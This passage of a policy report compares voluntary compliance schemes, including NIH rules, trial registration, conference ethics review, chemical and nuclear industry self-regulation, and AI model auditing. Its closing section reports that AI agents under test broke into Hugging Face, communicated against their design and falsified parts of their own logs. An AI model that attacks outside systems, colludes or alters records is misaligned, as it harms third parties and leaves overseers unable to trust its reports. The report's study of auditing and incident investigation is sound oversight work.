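These concessions make joining easier, but NIH has no grant to withdraw from a company that joins and then breaks the rules, or from one that never joins. Companies that ignore the guidelines have no duty to tell anyone, so it is also hard to know how many comply. Half a century after the first guidelines, NIH was still seeking ideas, in its *Request for Comment* on the 2026 draft, for encouraging voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in a new federal policy on DNA orders and recommends that Congress close it.

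### Cell lines with documented consent

Stem cell scientists also need cells, and since 2009 NIH has allowed its grants to pay for work on human embryonic stem cell lines only if the lines are in its registry. To list a line, an institution must submit evidence that the embryo's donors gave proper consent. In 2010 NIH turned down 47 lines from a Chicago clinic because the consent form had asked donors to give up legal claims against the clinic. Some of the lines carried mutations that cause inherited diseases, so the refusal kept NIH-funded scientists from using cells that would have been valuable for research.

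Stem cell banks can apply the same test to the cells. The UK Stem Cell Bank stores lines and supplies them to researchers. Its steering committee examines the origins of a line before the bank accepts it, and also considers requests to use it. The arrangement is partly a legal requirement, because scientists licensed in Britain to derive new embryonic lines must deposit a sample. A European registry issues certificates for lines whose origins and consent it has checked.

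This is an efficient way to enforce a standard because somebody checks the documents once, and every laboratory that later uses the line can rely on the result. Even researchers with private money have a good reason to choose a listed line, since they may want a federal grant later. But a signed form cannot prove that the donors understood it, and scientists can still use unlisted lines with private money where the law allows.

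The registry will lose influence if fewer researchers need embryonic stem cells. Scientists can now reprogram adult cells to behave in much the same way, without using an embryo. In 2026 NIH asked researchers which work still required embryonic stem cells, where the approved lines were sufficient and where other cells could replace them, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*.

An AI repository could similarly accept only datasets and models with documented origins and safety tests. But copying would be a bigger problem than it is for cells, because anyone can duplicate a downloaded model in minutes and pass it on without the documents.

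### Computing as a condition

Academic AI researchers are often short of computing power, so access to it could plausibly be made conditional on compliance, as with grants and cell lines. The main American public programme is the National AI Research Resource, which the NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024 with other agencies and technology companies. It gives researchers and teachers access to computers, data and models. Applicants describe their project and how much computing they need, and successful applicants must follow the suppliers' rules, such as those on security and lawful use.

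These existing conditions are much weaker than an ethics and society review. In January 2023, the federal task force that designed the resource had proposed something closer to one, with regular training for users and an ethics advisory board to help set criteria for judging proposals' effects on privacy and civil rights. The NSF could also borrow from Stanford by requiring a statement of risks for large allocations, while exempting a student who needs a few hours of computing for a class.

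A public computing programme would meet the first requirement for a gatekeeper reasonably well, at least for academics who cannot afford to rent thousands of chips. Checking compliance would be harder, because the operator knows how many hours a project uses but cannot tell from that whether the researchers are training the model they described or a more dangerous one. It would need to inspect their work, or ask for reports during the project and hold back part of the allocation until it received them.

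Cloud companies are a second source, offering researchers free or discounted computing. Recipients must already accept the provider's ordinary terms of use, which forbid things like illegal activity and attacks on other computers. A provider could go further and give credits only to projects that an independent committee had approved. This is still only a proposal, and it would be fairly weak where the credits are small, because a researcher who loses a few thousand dollars' worth of computing can often find it elsewhere. A provider that hopes to turn academics into paying customers also has little reason to make applying harder.

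### Access to advanced models

Some research requires a particular model rather than computing in general. Companies already restrict access to a few of their most capable systems. Since 2025 OpenAI has required organisations to verify their identity before using some of its advanced models through its programming interface. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity do legitimate work that the company's safeguards might otherwise block. Anthropic initially limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, mainly so they could find and fix software flaws.

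These conditions are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. They cover who the users are and what they do with the model, but generally do not require a committee to review the wider effects of the research. A developer could add that requirement, for example by giving biologists fuller access if their university had reviewed the project for misuse and agreed to report any accidents.

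A company that gives researchers access to its model can see what they ask the model to do and can cut them off at once, whereas a funder usually learns about a breach months later, if at all. But the company can monitor only work done on its own system, and researchers can download other capable models and modify them on their own machines. Making access conditional on compliance is therefore most effective while the restricted model can do something that freely available ones cannot.

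AI companies that choose who may study their products could also use an ethics condition to exclude researchers likely to embarrass them. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that companies' terms of use already discouraged independent safety research, because people who tested a model for weaknesses risked losing their accounts. The group wanted companies to protect good-faith research, and suggested that outside bodies could help decide who gets access. A university panel like the ESR might make those decisions more credibly than a company's own staff.

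### Companies that need none of these

All these incentives are weakest for the companies that train the most capable models. They have their own money, chips and models, so they do not need a $75,000 seed grant, a public computing allocation or permission to use a competitor's model. Stricter conditions on academic funding could widen the gap in oversight between universities, where a panel reviews the work, and companies, which may have no such review.

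Some AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies, and nearly all buy chips or chip manufacturing from others. A large supplier could in principle copy the NIH rule and insist that a customer apply a safety standard to all its models, including those it trains elsewhere. The supplier controls something scarce, but it would have to be willing to refuse one of its biggest customers, which might move to a rival. Some cloud companies also own shares in AI developers or compete with them, which gives them other reasons to supply or refuse them.

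Bernstein and his colleagues suggest that a company could set a similar condition internally by making approval for new staff or interns depend on an ethics review. Computing time would probably work even better at a frontier AI developer, since research teams compete for it and every large training run needs it. Such a rule could cover projects that no outside funder sees. But the executives who made the rule could also waive it for a project they wanted to finish quickly.

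## Making publication conditional on compliance

A researcher who needs no grant may still need to publish, because universities hire and promote people largely for their papers. Journals and conferences can therefore set conditions even on work they did not fund. Medical editors have used this power since 2005 to get clinical trials onto public registers, and AI conferences have used it since 2020 to make authors consider the harm their work could do. The medical editors have had the clearer effect, probably because registration is easier to check.

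### Unreported clinical trials

If a company publishes only the trials of a drug that went well, doctors who read the journals will think the drug works better than it does. Phillips, Desai and colleagues (2017), in *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration*, cite the example of antidepressants approved in the United States between 1987 and 2004. Only 70% of the trials that companies had submitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) appeared in a journal, and trials with positive findings were more likely to appear. Some papers also presented a result as positive when the FDA had judged it negative or neutral.

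Journals were partly to blame for some trial results going unpublished. In *Clinical trial registration*, De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2004) admitted that editors were less enthusiastic about trials in which a new treatment did worse than the standard one, and least interested in inconclusive trials. They added that results threatening someone's financial interests were particularly likely to stay hidden. Most of the authors edited journals belonging to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), such as *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

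The editors of the committee's eleven journals announced that they would consider a trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public register before enrolling the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began enrolling after 1 July 2005, and trials already under way had to be registered by 13 September. The register had to be free, open to everyone and run by a non-profit organisation. Each entry had to give the treatments, the hypothesis, the funder and the primary outcome, which is the main result the researchers plan to measure. A company could no longer hide that a trial had taken place, and readers could check whether the researchers had replaced a disappointing primary outcome with a better one.

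The editors expected companies to complain that registration would reveal their plans to competitors. They answered that greater public confidence in research would make up for this.

### Registrations before and after the deadline

At the time of the editors' announcement, ClinicalTrials.gov, run by the US National Library of Medicine, was the only register they knew of that met their requirements. Zarin, Tse and Ide (2005), in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered studies on 20 May and 22,714 on 11 October, a rise of 73%. Most of the increase came in the weeks around the September deadline. The number of trials registered by companies rose from 2,064 to 4,734, and the number registered by universities, foundations and similar organisations rose from 273 to 4,825.

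Some companies registered their trials without revealing much about them. In May, 120 of Merck's 132 entries for drug trials did not identify the drug. That month the editors warned, in *Update on Trials Registration* (2005), that they would not accept meaningless phrases such as "investigational drug", and by October Merck had only one such entry left. But Novartis stated a primary outcome for only eight of the 239 trials it registered over the summer, while Pfizer did so for 221 of 224. The editors required this item, but the register let companies leave it blank, so an editor who checked only for a registration number would not have noticed that it was missing.

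### The effect of the editors and the effect of the law

In September 2007 Congress required researchers to register most trials of drugs and medical devices that the FDA regulates, and to post many of the results. Registration had already become common. Laine, Horton and colleagues (2007) reported in *Update on Trials Registration* that ClinicalTrials.gov listed more than 40,000 trials in April 2007 and was gaining over 200 a week.

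An older American law required companies to register some trials of drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions, but only trials under a formal FDA application to test a new drug. Zarin and colleagues found that the number of registered company studies outside such applications rose from 77 to 1,348 in the summer of 2005, even though the law did not require companies to register them. Registrations on a Japanese register also reached a peak around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. They then fell below 40 a month for about two and a half years, so part of the surge there was probably a backlog of existing trials.

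Besides pressure from the editors, companies faced public anger over safety problems with the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil, and Congress was considering a stricter law. This may have made companies more willing to register trials, but it does not explain why so many did so within the same few weeks.

Phillips and colleagues measured the 2007 law's own effect using 183 trials behind 30 new drugs for heart disease and diabetes. Companies registered 70% of the trials that finished before the law took effect and all of those that finished afterwards. The share with results on the register rose from 28% to 90%, although the editors had never required researchers to post results there.

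Before the law, companies had registered 79% of the trials that the FDA considered positive but only 40% of the rest. Some of these trials finished before the editors' rule began, but the gap also points to a weakness in that rule. Refusing to publish a trial puts little pressure on a company that doesn't want it published, whereas the law applied whether or not the company wanted to publish.

In other respects the editors' rule is stricter. COGR, an association of American research institutions, notes in a comparison of the two that the editors' rule covers every type of treatment and requires registration before the first participant enrols. The law allows registration up to 21 days after that, so researchers can obey the law and still break the editors' rule.

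### Journals that published late or unregistered trials

Many journals outside the committee also say they follow its rule. Gopal, Wallach and colleagues (2018), in *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration*, examined 486 trials in ten leading American specialty journals, all of which endorsed registration. They found no registration for 47 of the trials, and the trial investigators had registered 99 others more than 30 days after enrolment began. In 67 of those 99, the investigators could have seen some patients' results before publicly stating the primary outcome.

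Of the unregistered trials, 89% reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of the registered ones. Selective reporting could explain this, though the unregistered trials may have differed in other ways. Compliance was lower still in a broader group of journals, where Harriman and Patel (2016), in *When are clinical trials registered?*, found that researchers had registered only 33 of 108 trials in advance.

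A rejected author can also try another journal. In *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ*, Blanco, Loder and colleagues (2026) followed 176 trials submitted to *The BMJ*, an ICMJE member, without proper advance registration. Of these, 155 were eventually published, 96 of them in journals that claimed to follow the ICMJE's recommendations. Only 24 of the published papers acknowledged the problem. *The BMJ* had also asked some researchers whose trials were registered late whether they had registered in advance. Of the 72 who answered, 60 wrongly said yes. Some may have misunderstood the question, but an editor could have caught the error by comparing the registration date with the trial's start date.

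In the simple model of joining and cheating, the chance of detection and the penalty were therefore both low. Half of the published trials appeared within a year of their submission to *The BMJ*. The ICMJE cannot check whether journals apply its rule. In April 2025 it withdrew its list of journals that claimed to apply it, because of doubts about the list's accuracy.

The rule still seems to have some influence. *Investigation of trial registration as part of a research integrity assessment* found that researchers had registered in advance 69% of the COVID-19 trials published in journals that complied with the ICMJE's policy, compared with 26% of those published in other journals. But the difference may arise because careful researchers prefer stricter journals.

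Strict enforcement can also work against the rule's purpose. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, pointed out that an editor who rejects an unregistered trial may help to keep its results hidden. Publishing the trial with a clear notice would avoid that, but if editors did this for every trial registered late, researchers would have less reason to register on time. Blanco and colleagues would allow exceptions only in specific circumstances that an editor can verify and that are explained in the paper. *The BMJ* made an exception for a team whose first attempt to register had failed because of a wrong email address.

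### Broader impact statements at NeurIPS

AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences, and NeurIPS is among the most prestigious. In 2020 it began requiring every paper to include a statement about the work's possible effects on society, good and bad. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

The average statement was 169 words long. In 10% of the papers, authors effectively declined to write one, which NeurIPS allowed for very theoretical work. The shortest statements read "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. Authors used words for benefits and strengths more often than words for harms and limitations. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) analysed several hundred of the statements by theme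 and found that authors raised issues such as privacy, jobs and the environment, and sometimes suggested ways to reduce the harm.

Ashurst and colleagues concluded that the requirement had prompted some authors to think carefully, but that authors had an incentive to play down harm and little reason to put in much effort. The statements also cannot show whether anyone changed a project as a result. At Stanford, by contrast, reviewers could withhold a grant until the researchers promised specific safeguards.

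In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, after authors asked for more guidance and flexibility. One question was whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they omit the checklist, but authors may answer "no" to a question if they give a reason. The conference is therefore much stricter about whether authors include the checklist than about how well they answer it.

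### Ethics review and the rules for 2026

NeurIPS also introduced a separate ethics review in 2020. If technical reviewers see a possible problem, they can refer the paper to ethics reviewers, who advise on the risks and how the authors could reduce them. The risks may include discrimination, surveillance, threats to security or damage to the environment, according to NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024). In the first year, ethics reviewers examined 13 of more than 9,000 submissions, and the conference rejected four of them on ethical grounds.

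Rejection is still rare. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, although the programme committee may reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. When this has happened, the conference has given the authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It keeps ethics reviews confidential, though authors whose papers are accepted may publish theirs. Confidentiality protects authors from embarrassment but prevents other researchers from learning what the conference considers unacceptable.

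Other leading conferences have similar rules:

- ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template offered a stock sentence for authors who thought no particular consequence needed highlighting.
- ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main conferences on language processing, has a checklist largely based on the NeurIPS one. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells reviewers to look for an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. A risky practice could pass this test once enough researchers had adopted it.
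- FAccT (2026), a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, asks reviewers to apply the code of ethics of the ACM, a professional society for computing.
- ECML PKDD, a European conference, drafted a code in February 2026. ECML PKDD's *Ethics* (2026) names the code of ICLR, another leading AI conference, as its inspiration.

The conferences are thus developing roughly the same standard by copying one another, without a body like the ICMJE to set a single rule and a date for adopting it.

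### The Partnership on AI's recommendations

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, tried to set broader norms in May 2021. Its paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* compared AI with biosecurity and cybersecurity, where researchers routinely handle information that could help someone do harm. It made six recommendations. Researchers should disclose more in their papers and talk openly about the consequences of their work. Heads of research should consider those consequences earlier in a project and praise staff who identify harmful ones. Conferences and journals should assess consequences during peer review and set up a separate process for risky papers.

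The last two recommendations are now fairly common at conferences, but NeurIPS had introduced an impact statement and an ethics review the year before, so the Partnership deserves little of the credit. Earlier review within projects did not become a general condition of publication. The Partnership had no way to enforce its advice, and it later advertised for a research fellow to study why the field found responsible publication hard to adopt. By 2023 it was also writing guidance for companies on releasing models, which had become a more pressing concern than papers.

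### Checking a date and judging a prediction

An editor can check whether researchers registered a trial on time by comparing the registration date with the date the first patient enrolled, and two careful editors should reach the same answer. They could easily disagree about whether a new training method will do more harm than good, and neither could prove the other wrong for years. If a conference requires authors to discuss possible misuse, a bland paragraph meets the requirement as fully as a thorough investigation. Journals often fail to enforce even the registration rule, as the experience of *The BMJ* shows, so conferences should not expect much from a misuse requirement, which is harder to enforce.

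Medical editors enforce their rule at publication, but researchers have to meet it before the trial begins, often years earlier. AI researchers can write an impact statement just before they submit the paper. By the time the NeurIPS ethics reviewers start work in July, the authors have already run their experiments and may have posted the paper online. Rejecting it can't undo an accident during training or keep a dangerous method secret once it is online. The reviewers can still persuade the authors to add a warning or withhold a dataset.

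A conference could come closer to the medical rule by refusing papers on certain dangerous experiments unless an independent committee had approved the experiments before they began. The organisers could easily check the date of approval, but they would still know little about how good the review had been. They would also have to agree on which experiments the rule covered, and AI researchers have no definition of a dangerous experiment comparable to the ICMJE's one-sentence definition of a clinical trial.

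### Companies that publish less

In 2020, much of the research done in companies still went through these conferences. About 39% of NeurIPS papers had at least one author from industry, and 13% had one from Google. OpenAI presented GPT-3 there, but when it announced GPT-4 in 2023, it published its own technical report, which left out the model's size, training data and training methods. Other frontier AI developers now describe their main models in reports that no conference has reviewed. A company that never submits its most important work has no reason to fear rejection, much as drug companies had little to lose by keeping a failed trial out of the journals.

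These companies still publish some research, partly because good scientists want their work to be known. A conference could accept papers only from companies that apply a safety standard to all their projects, as the NIH requires universities to do. But this would punish authors for decisions made elsewhere in their company, and the conference would lose papers that its audience wants to hear. Authors could post their work online instead. Drug companies have a stronger reason to satisfy editors, because doctors rely on published trials when they choose treatments. A business choosing an AI model can test it for itself, so the developer needs a conference's approval less.

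## How compliance is checked and breaches are punished

A journal editor can easily look up when researchers registered a trial. Most promises about safety are harder to check because the evidence is inside the organisation that made them, and the organisation has to let someone in to examine it. The table lists the usual methods of checking, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the checker sees | Who usually pays | Worst likely penalty |
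|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Only the answers the organisation gives | The organisation | Embarrassment, if someone exposes a false report |
| Published documents | Whatever the organisation or the law makes public | The organisation pays to publish, and outsiders pay for their own analysis | Bad publicity |
| Review by peers | Staff, records and premises during a visit | Members, who also lend the reviewers | Pressure from colleagues |
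| Outside audit | Records and staff within an agreed scope | The audited organisation | Loss of a certificate |
| Inspection with power to expel | Staff at work, as well as records and premises | All members, through dues | Expulsion, and loss of whatever depends on membership |

The chemical industry has tried both audits and published figures. Published figures can reveal more than an audit if the law specifies what they must include and the auditor examines the wrong thing.

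### Self-assessment in the chemical industry

The main American chemical trade association created Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after the Bhopal disaster. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how it worked in its first decade. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required these practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount, so a company could arguably comply by making a small change such as using less office paper.

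Every year each company assessed its own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No outsider had to confirm the report. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so. Instead it took what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, holding thousands of meetings a year at which leading firms could put pressure on the laggards.

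To test the programme, King and Lenox used factories' compulsory reports of their toxic emissions for 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level.

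Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they reduced their relative emissions more slowly afterwards. Total emissions in the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other companies did. In a stricter test, which compared each company with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. However, that test relied only on data from the few companies that joined or left during the period. The safest reading is that the programme did not make members improve faster, and it may have slowed them down.

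King and Lenox suggest that poor performers used membership to protect themselves. Outsiders could not easily tell members apart, and after an accident a company could argue that it had followed accepted practice. The dirtiest companies had the most to gain from this protection.

This explanation only partly fits the data. The programme was compulsory for members of the trade association, so most companies taking part in 1990 had presumably joined the association before the programme existed. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later, or that clean ones left. It seems more likely that polluters who were already members made less effort once the programme gave them some protection from criticism. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies and so looked dirtier than they were.

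Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, later estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted statistically for the fact that companies choose whether to join. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year on average, so the increase equals roughly four years of average reductions.

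The evidence on accidents is more favourable. The same two economists studied serious accidents in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* Li and Khanna, in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, count that study among the positive findings about the programme. A company may take a code on accidents more seriously than one on routine emissions because an explosion can destroy its own plant and kill its own workers, while emissions mostly harm other people.

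### Outside certification

The association replied to the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member had to have its management system certified by an outside auditor, which the company hired and paid.

King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance. He cited a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise.

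Studies of what happened after 2005 are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that, on average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. Emissions vary a lot from year to year and accidents are rare, so these studies could have missed a small benefit.

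One likely reason is that the auditors were checking the management system. A company can keep good records, train its staff and hold regular reviews while emitting as much as before. The ISO 14001 certificate also covers a management system, yet Potoski and Prakash found that it reduced the time factories spent in breach of clean air rules. They measured legal compliance, which a better system may directly improve, because many breaches come from missed deadlines and neglected equipment. An audit of procedures may therefore catch carelessness without making a company change a profitable but harmful process.

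### Accreditation for animal and human research

Research accreditation combines an outside audit with review by peers. An institution that wants accreditation from AAALAC International, the body for animal research, writes a detailed description of its animal housing, veterinary care and oversight committee. Experienced veterinarians and scientists from other institutions then tour the animal rooms, interview staff and read the committee's records. AAALAC's council decides whether to grant accreditation, and visitors return every three years.

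AAHRPP, which accredits programmes that protect human research participants, started in 2001, after the deaths of volunteers had damaged public confidence in clinical research. Its process is similar. The institution assesses itself against AAHRPP's standards, corrects what it can and applies. Visitors then interview researchers, administrators and members of the institutional review board. The first accreditation lasts three years and later ones five. Both bodies charge the institutions they accredit. They can demand corrections, put an institution on probation or withdraw its accreditation, but they cannot stop an experiment.

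There is little good evidence that accredited institutions do better. In 2015 Justin Goodman and Alka Chandna, who worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, and the sociologist Casey Borch compared federal inspection records and found that AAALAC-accredited laboratories had more violations of animal welfare law on average than other laboratories, even after allowing for the number of animals. The campaign group opposes animal experiments, and accredited institutions may do more complicated work that gives inspectors more to find. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that accreditation reliably means better care. AAHRPP publishes figures such as how long its accredited institutions take to review a study, but these do not show whether participants are safer than they would be elsewhere.

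Regulators have relied on accreditation. In 2019 the US Department of Agriculture began allowing its inspectors to examine only part of an animal research laboratory on a routine visit if the laboratory was accredited by AAALAC. This saves the department money, but it also reduces the chance that anyone will notice if an accreditor has been too lenient.

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

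The nuclear industry has the strongest voluntary system of inspection. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the companies that ran American nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and inspect every plant against them. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) gives the fullest account of INPO's early years. Its title refers to the operators' belief that an accident at any one plant could put them all out of business.

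The NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) describes the current arrangements in a part that INPO wrote about itself. Inspectors visit each plant about every two years, alternating between full reviews and smaller visits. In a full review, 18 to 25 specialists examine areas ranging from maintenance to fire protection and watch the control room crew deal with simulated emergencies. Many of the specialists work for other power companies, which were expected to lend INPO about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Between visits, INPO monitors each plant's operating data. Its budget of about $110 million comes mainly from members' dues, which depend on how many sites and reactors each member has.

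The inspectors give each plant an overall mark from 1, the best, to 5. As of 2010, INPO's president met the chief executives alone at the annual conference and told them every plant's mark. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain the mark then and there. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. Rees attributes much of INPO's success to this kind of pressure between people who know one another and understand the technology.

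The chemical companies also tried peer pressure, but their executives judged one another on self-assessments, whereas INPO's members see inspection results. Power companies also had less reason to cut corners, because regulation limited competition between them when Rees was writing.

If a poorly performing company does not respond, INPO goes to its chief executive, then to its board, and can finally suspend its membership. Suspension would be expensive. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the mutual company that insures the plants against damage and lost output, receives INPO's inspection reports and has charged lower premiums for plants with better marks. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, and might lose its cover.

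The last resort is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can shut a plant down. Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO finds that a company has broken federal rules, it tells the company to report the breach and makes sure the agency learns of it.

INPO needed the federal regulator's backing at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From late 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep at work, and the company did too little about them. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut. When the company proposed a plan for restarting it, INPO assembled an industry panel that condemned the plan, and several senior executives lost their jobs. INPO gained a great deal of authority from this episode, though its private warnings had failed for more than two years before the regulator acted.

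### How well INPO works

American nuclear plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and their workers receive less radiation. It is hard to say how much of this is due to INPO, because federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the power companies most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily settle the question, because INPO's members must keep its reports confidential. By contrast, economists were able to use public emissions data to find that Responsible Care was not working.

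The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the steel lid of the reactor, although both INPO and the federal agency had been inspecting the plant for years.

INPO now has trouble attracting new companies. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a government pilot scheme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and an adviser to one wanted to know first how the government would regulate very small reactors. The federal regulator, the NRC, was planning fewer inspections, partly because the industry's safety culture was so strong. Its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". If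 the NRC inspects less because INPO inspects so thoroughly, a company that stays out of INPO could get less oversight from both.

### What an AI auditor would need to see

Suppose a frontier AI developer promises to test every new model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it widely. The company's published reports cover only the tests of models it chose to write about. To check the promise, an auditor would need a list of every model the company had trained, the date staff first used each one, the original test results and a chance to repeat some of the tests.

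The hardest part is making sure that the company's list of models is complete. A financial auditor compares a company's accounts with statements from its bank. Similarly, an AI auditor could compare the list with records of how the company used its computer chips, and ask about any large amount of computing that the listed models did not account for. This would work better if some of the records came from a cloud provider, since the company could not edit those.

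Checking other promises requires access to the models. If a company says that a model cannot help someone build a weapon, the auditor needs to test the version without safeguards as well as the public one. If the company says that a model does not deceive its users, the auditor needs to read the reasoning that the model writes out, and perhaps examine how it was trained. In 2024 Stephen Casper, a computer scientist then at MIT, and his colleagues argued that a rigorous audit required more than sending questions to a model from outside. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internal workings and to documents about how the company had built and tested it.

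Software can help check and enforce compliance. *Beyond Training* rates 20 technical methods for monitoring AI systems in use, verifying facts about them and enforcing rules, and finds that 15 already have a commercial basis. But their readiness depends on the provider cooperating, and a provider could, for example, lie about which model it is running. An auditor who has to assume good faith can catch mistakes but will have trouble catching deliberate concealment.

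Companies have legitimate reasons to limit auditors' access. Keeping a copy of the model in an auditor's office gives spies another opportunity to steal it, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry secrets between them. Auditing on the developer's premises reduces both risks, but it also lets the developer control what the auditor can take away.

### Auditing practice in 2025 and 2026

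In a 2022 study for Microsoft, RAND Europe reviewed voluntary labels and codes for AI, many of which were not yet widely accepted. Some labels relied on an audit against fixed criteria, while codes of conduct mostly stated principles. The researchers warned that the cost of assessment could deter smaller businesses. Cost should matter less to the few companies that spend billions of dollars on training models.

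Those companies have since tried several kinds of checking. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published results from tests each had run on the other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. This was a fairly pure form of review by peers, since each company knew what to look for and neither had to pay the other. But they tested models that were already public, so neither learned much about what its rival was using internally.

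METR, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, went further in its 2026 *Frontier Risk Report*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' reasoning and see unpublished evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. The companies could decide which confidential facts METR published, but had no editorial control over its conclusions. This arrangement is closer to an outside audit, although each company took part voluntarily and could decline next time.

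In January 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Such a scale would help readers tell audits apart, since the word is now used for anything from a week of testing to a full inspection. AI companies also made a promise about audits in their Joint Commitment of September 2026, and some legislators want the government to certify auditors.

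### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 communicated with one another and about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms on which they worked.

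METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had been involved, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI suggested the question of whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or plans to prevent a repeat. They also left out related incidents before and after the agreed dates, including a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

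At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 records of individual agents, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted this sample's limits in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied another 1,196 records, some of which overlapped with the first set. To test whether anything important was still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the record of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had the vast majority of the relevant activity. The first sample alone would have given them a much poorer basis for judging how the agents cooperated.

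Two other problems are specific to AI. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had also falsified parts of their own records, whereas inspectors at a power station usually only have to consider whether employees have done so. The investigators found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records, but could not rule out better-hidden cases.

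OpenAI could remove any confidential information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. They describe the company as forthcoming, and its willingness to keep supplying data supports this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American plane crashes, has legal powers to demand evidence and publishes its own conclusions.

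METR had called for more than it got. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted outsiders to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's remedies would work. This could take weeks or months, and investigators would need to run the models involved and analyse the training data. In the OpenAI case, investigators could not use the main model, which the company had shut down and closed to its own researchers as well.

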